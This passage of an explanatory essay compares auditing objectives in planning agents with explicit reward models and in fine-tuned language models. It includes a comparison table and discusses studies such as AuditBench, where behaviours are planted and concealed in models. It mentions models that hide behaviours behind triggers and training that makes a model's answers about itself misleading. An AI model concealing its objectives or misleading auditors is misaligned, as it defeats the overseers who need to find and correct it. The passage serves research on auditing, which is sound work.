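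These limits apply to any agent, including a planning agent that an auditor can only watch. But an auditor with access to a planning agent's world model could fix the blood pressure in the model and read its predictions for both treatments. Those predictions would be useful even if they were false, because the auditor wants to know what the agent will choose. Bellot and colleagues say their results help justify the claim that designing and inferring world models matters for predictable AI.

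A language model has no separate world model for an auditor to query, but the auditor can describe such a patient and see which treatment the language model recommends. Thousands of new situations can easily be tried in text, whereas testing a robot requires a simulator or a real kitchen. The quality of the test depends on the descriptions, and it can't cover situations nobody thinks to describe.

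### The two kinds of agent compared

On the four tests of an auditable objective, each kind of agent has advantages that the other lacks.

| Test | Planning agent with an explicit reward model | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The auditor can find the reward model, but the value function, policy and world model may also determine choices | Preferences are spread through the weights, unless developers keep a reward model to select replies |
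| Understanding | A short rule is easy to read, while a learned reward model needs experiments | The model can answer questions and interpretability tools give clues, but training can make the answers misleading |
| Prediction | The auditor can simulate and score plans, but may miss errors shared by the agent's components | The auditor can test many situations in text, but may miss the one that triggers a hidden behaviour |
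| Change | An edit to rewards within the planning horizon can work at the next decision, while other edits need retraining | New instructions can work at once, while changing the weights needs more training and may alter answers without altering behaviour |

The planning agent has the clearer advantage in locating the objective, and in changing it when the planner uses the reward model directly. The two systems are much closer in how easy the objective is to understand if the reward model is a large network, and in how easy behavior is to predict if the agent relies heavily on its value function or policy.

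None of these studies planted the same objective in both kinds of agent and gave auditors equal time to find it. Their success rates can't show which kind is harder to audit, because finding one of 14 concealed behaviours in a conversation is a different task from judging whether a reward model correctly labels unsafe states in a navigation game.

The outcome of a direct comparison would also depend on where researchers planted the objective. If they made the cleaning robot prefer the hallway by adding a line to its reward model, an auditor could find it in minutes. If they instead raised the hallway's rating in the value function, the auditor could read the whole reward model and find nothing wrong. A fair experiment would have to try both, as AuditBench did by using more than one way to plant and conceal each behaviour.
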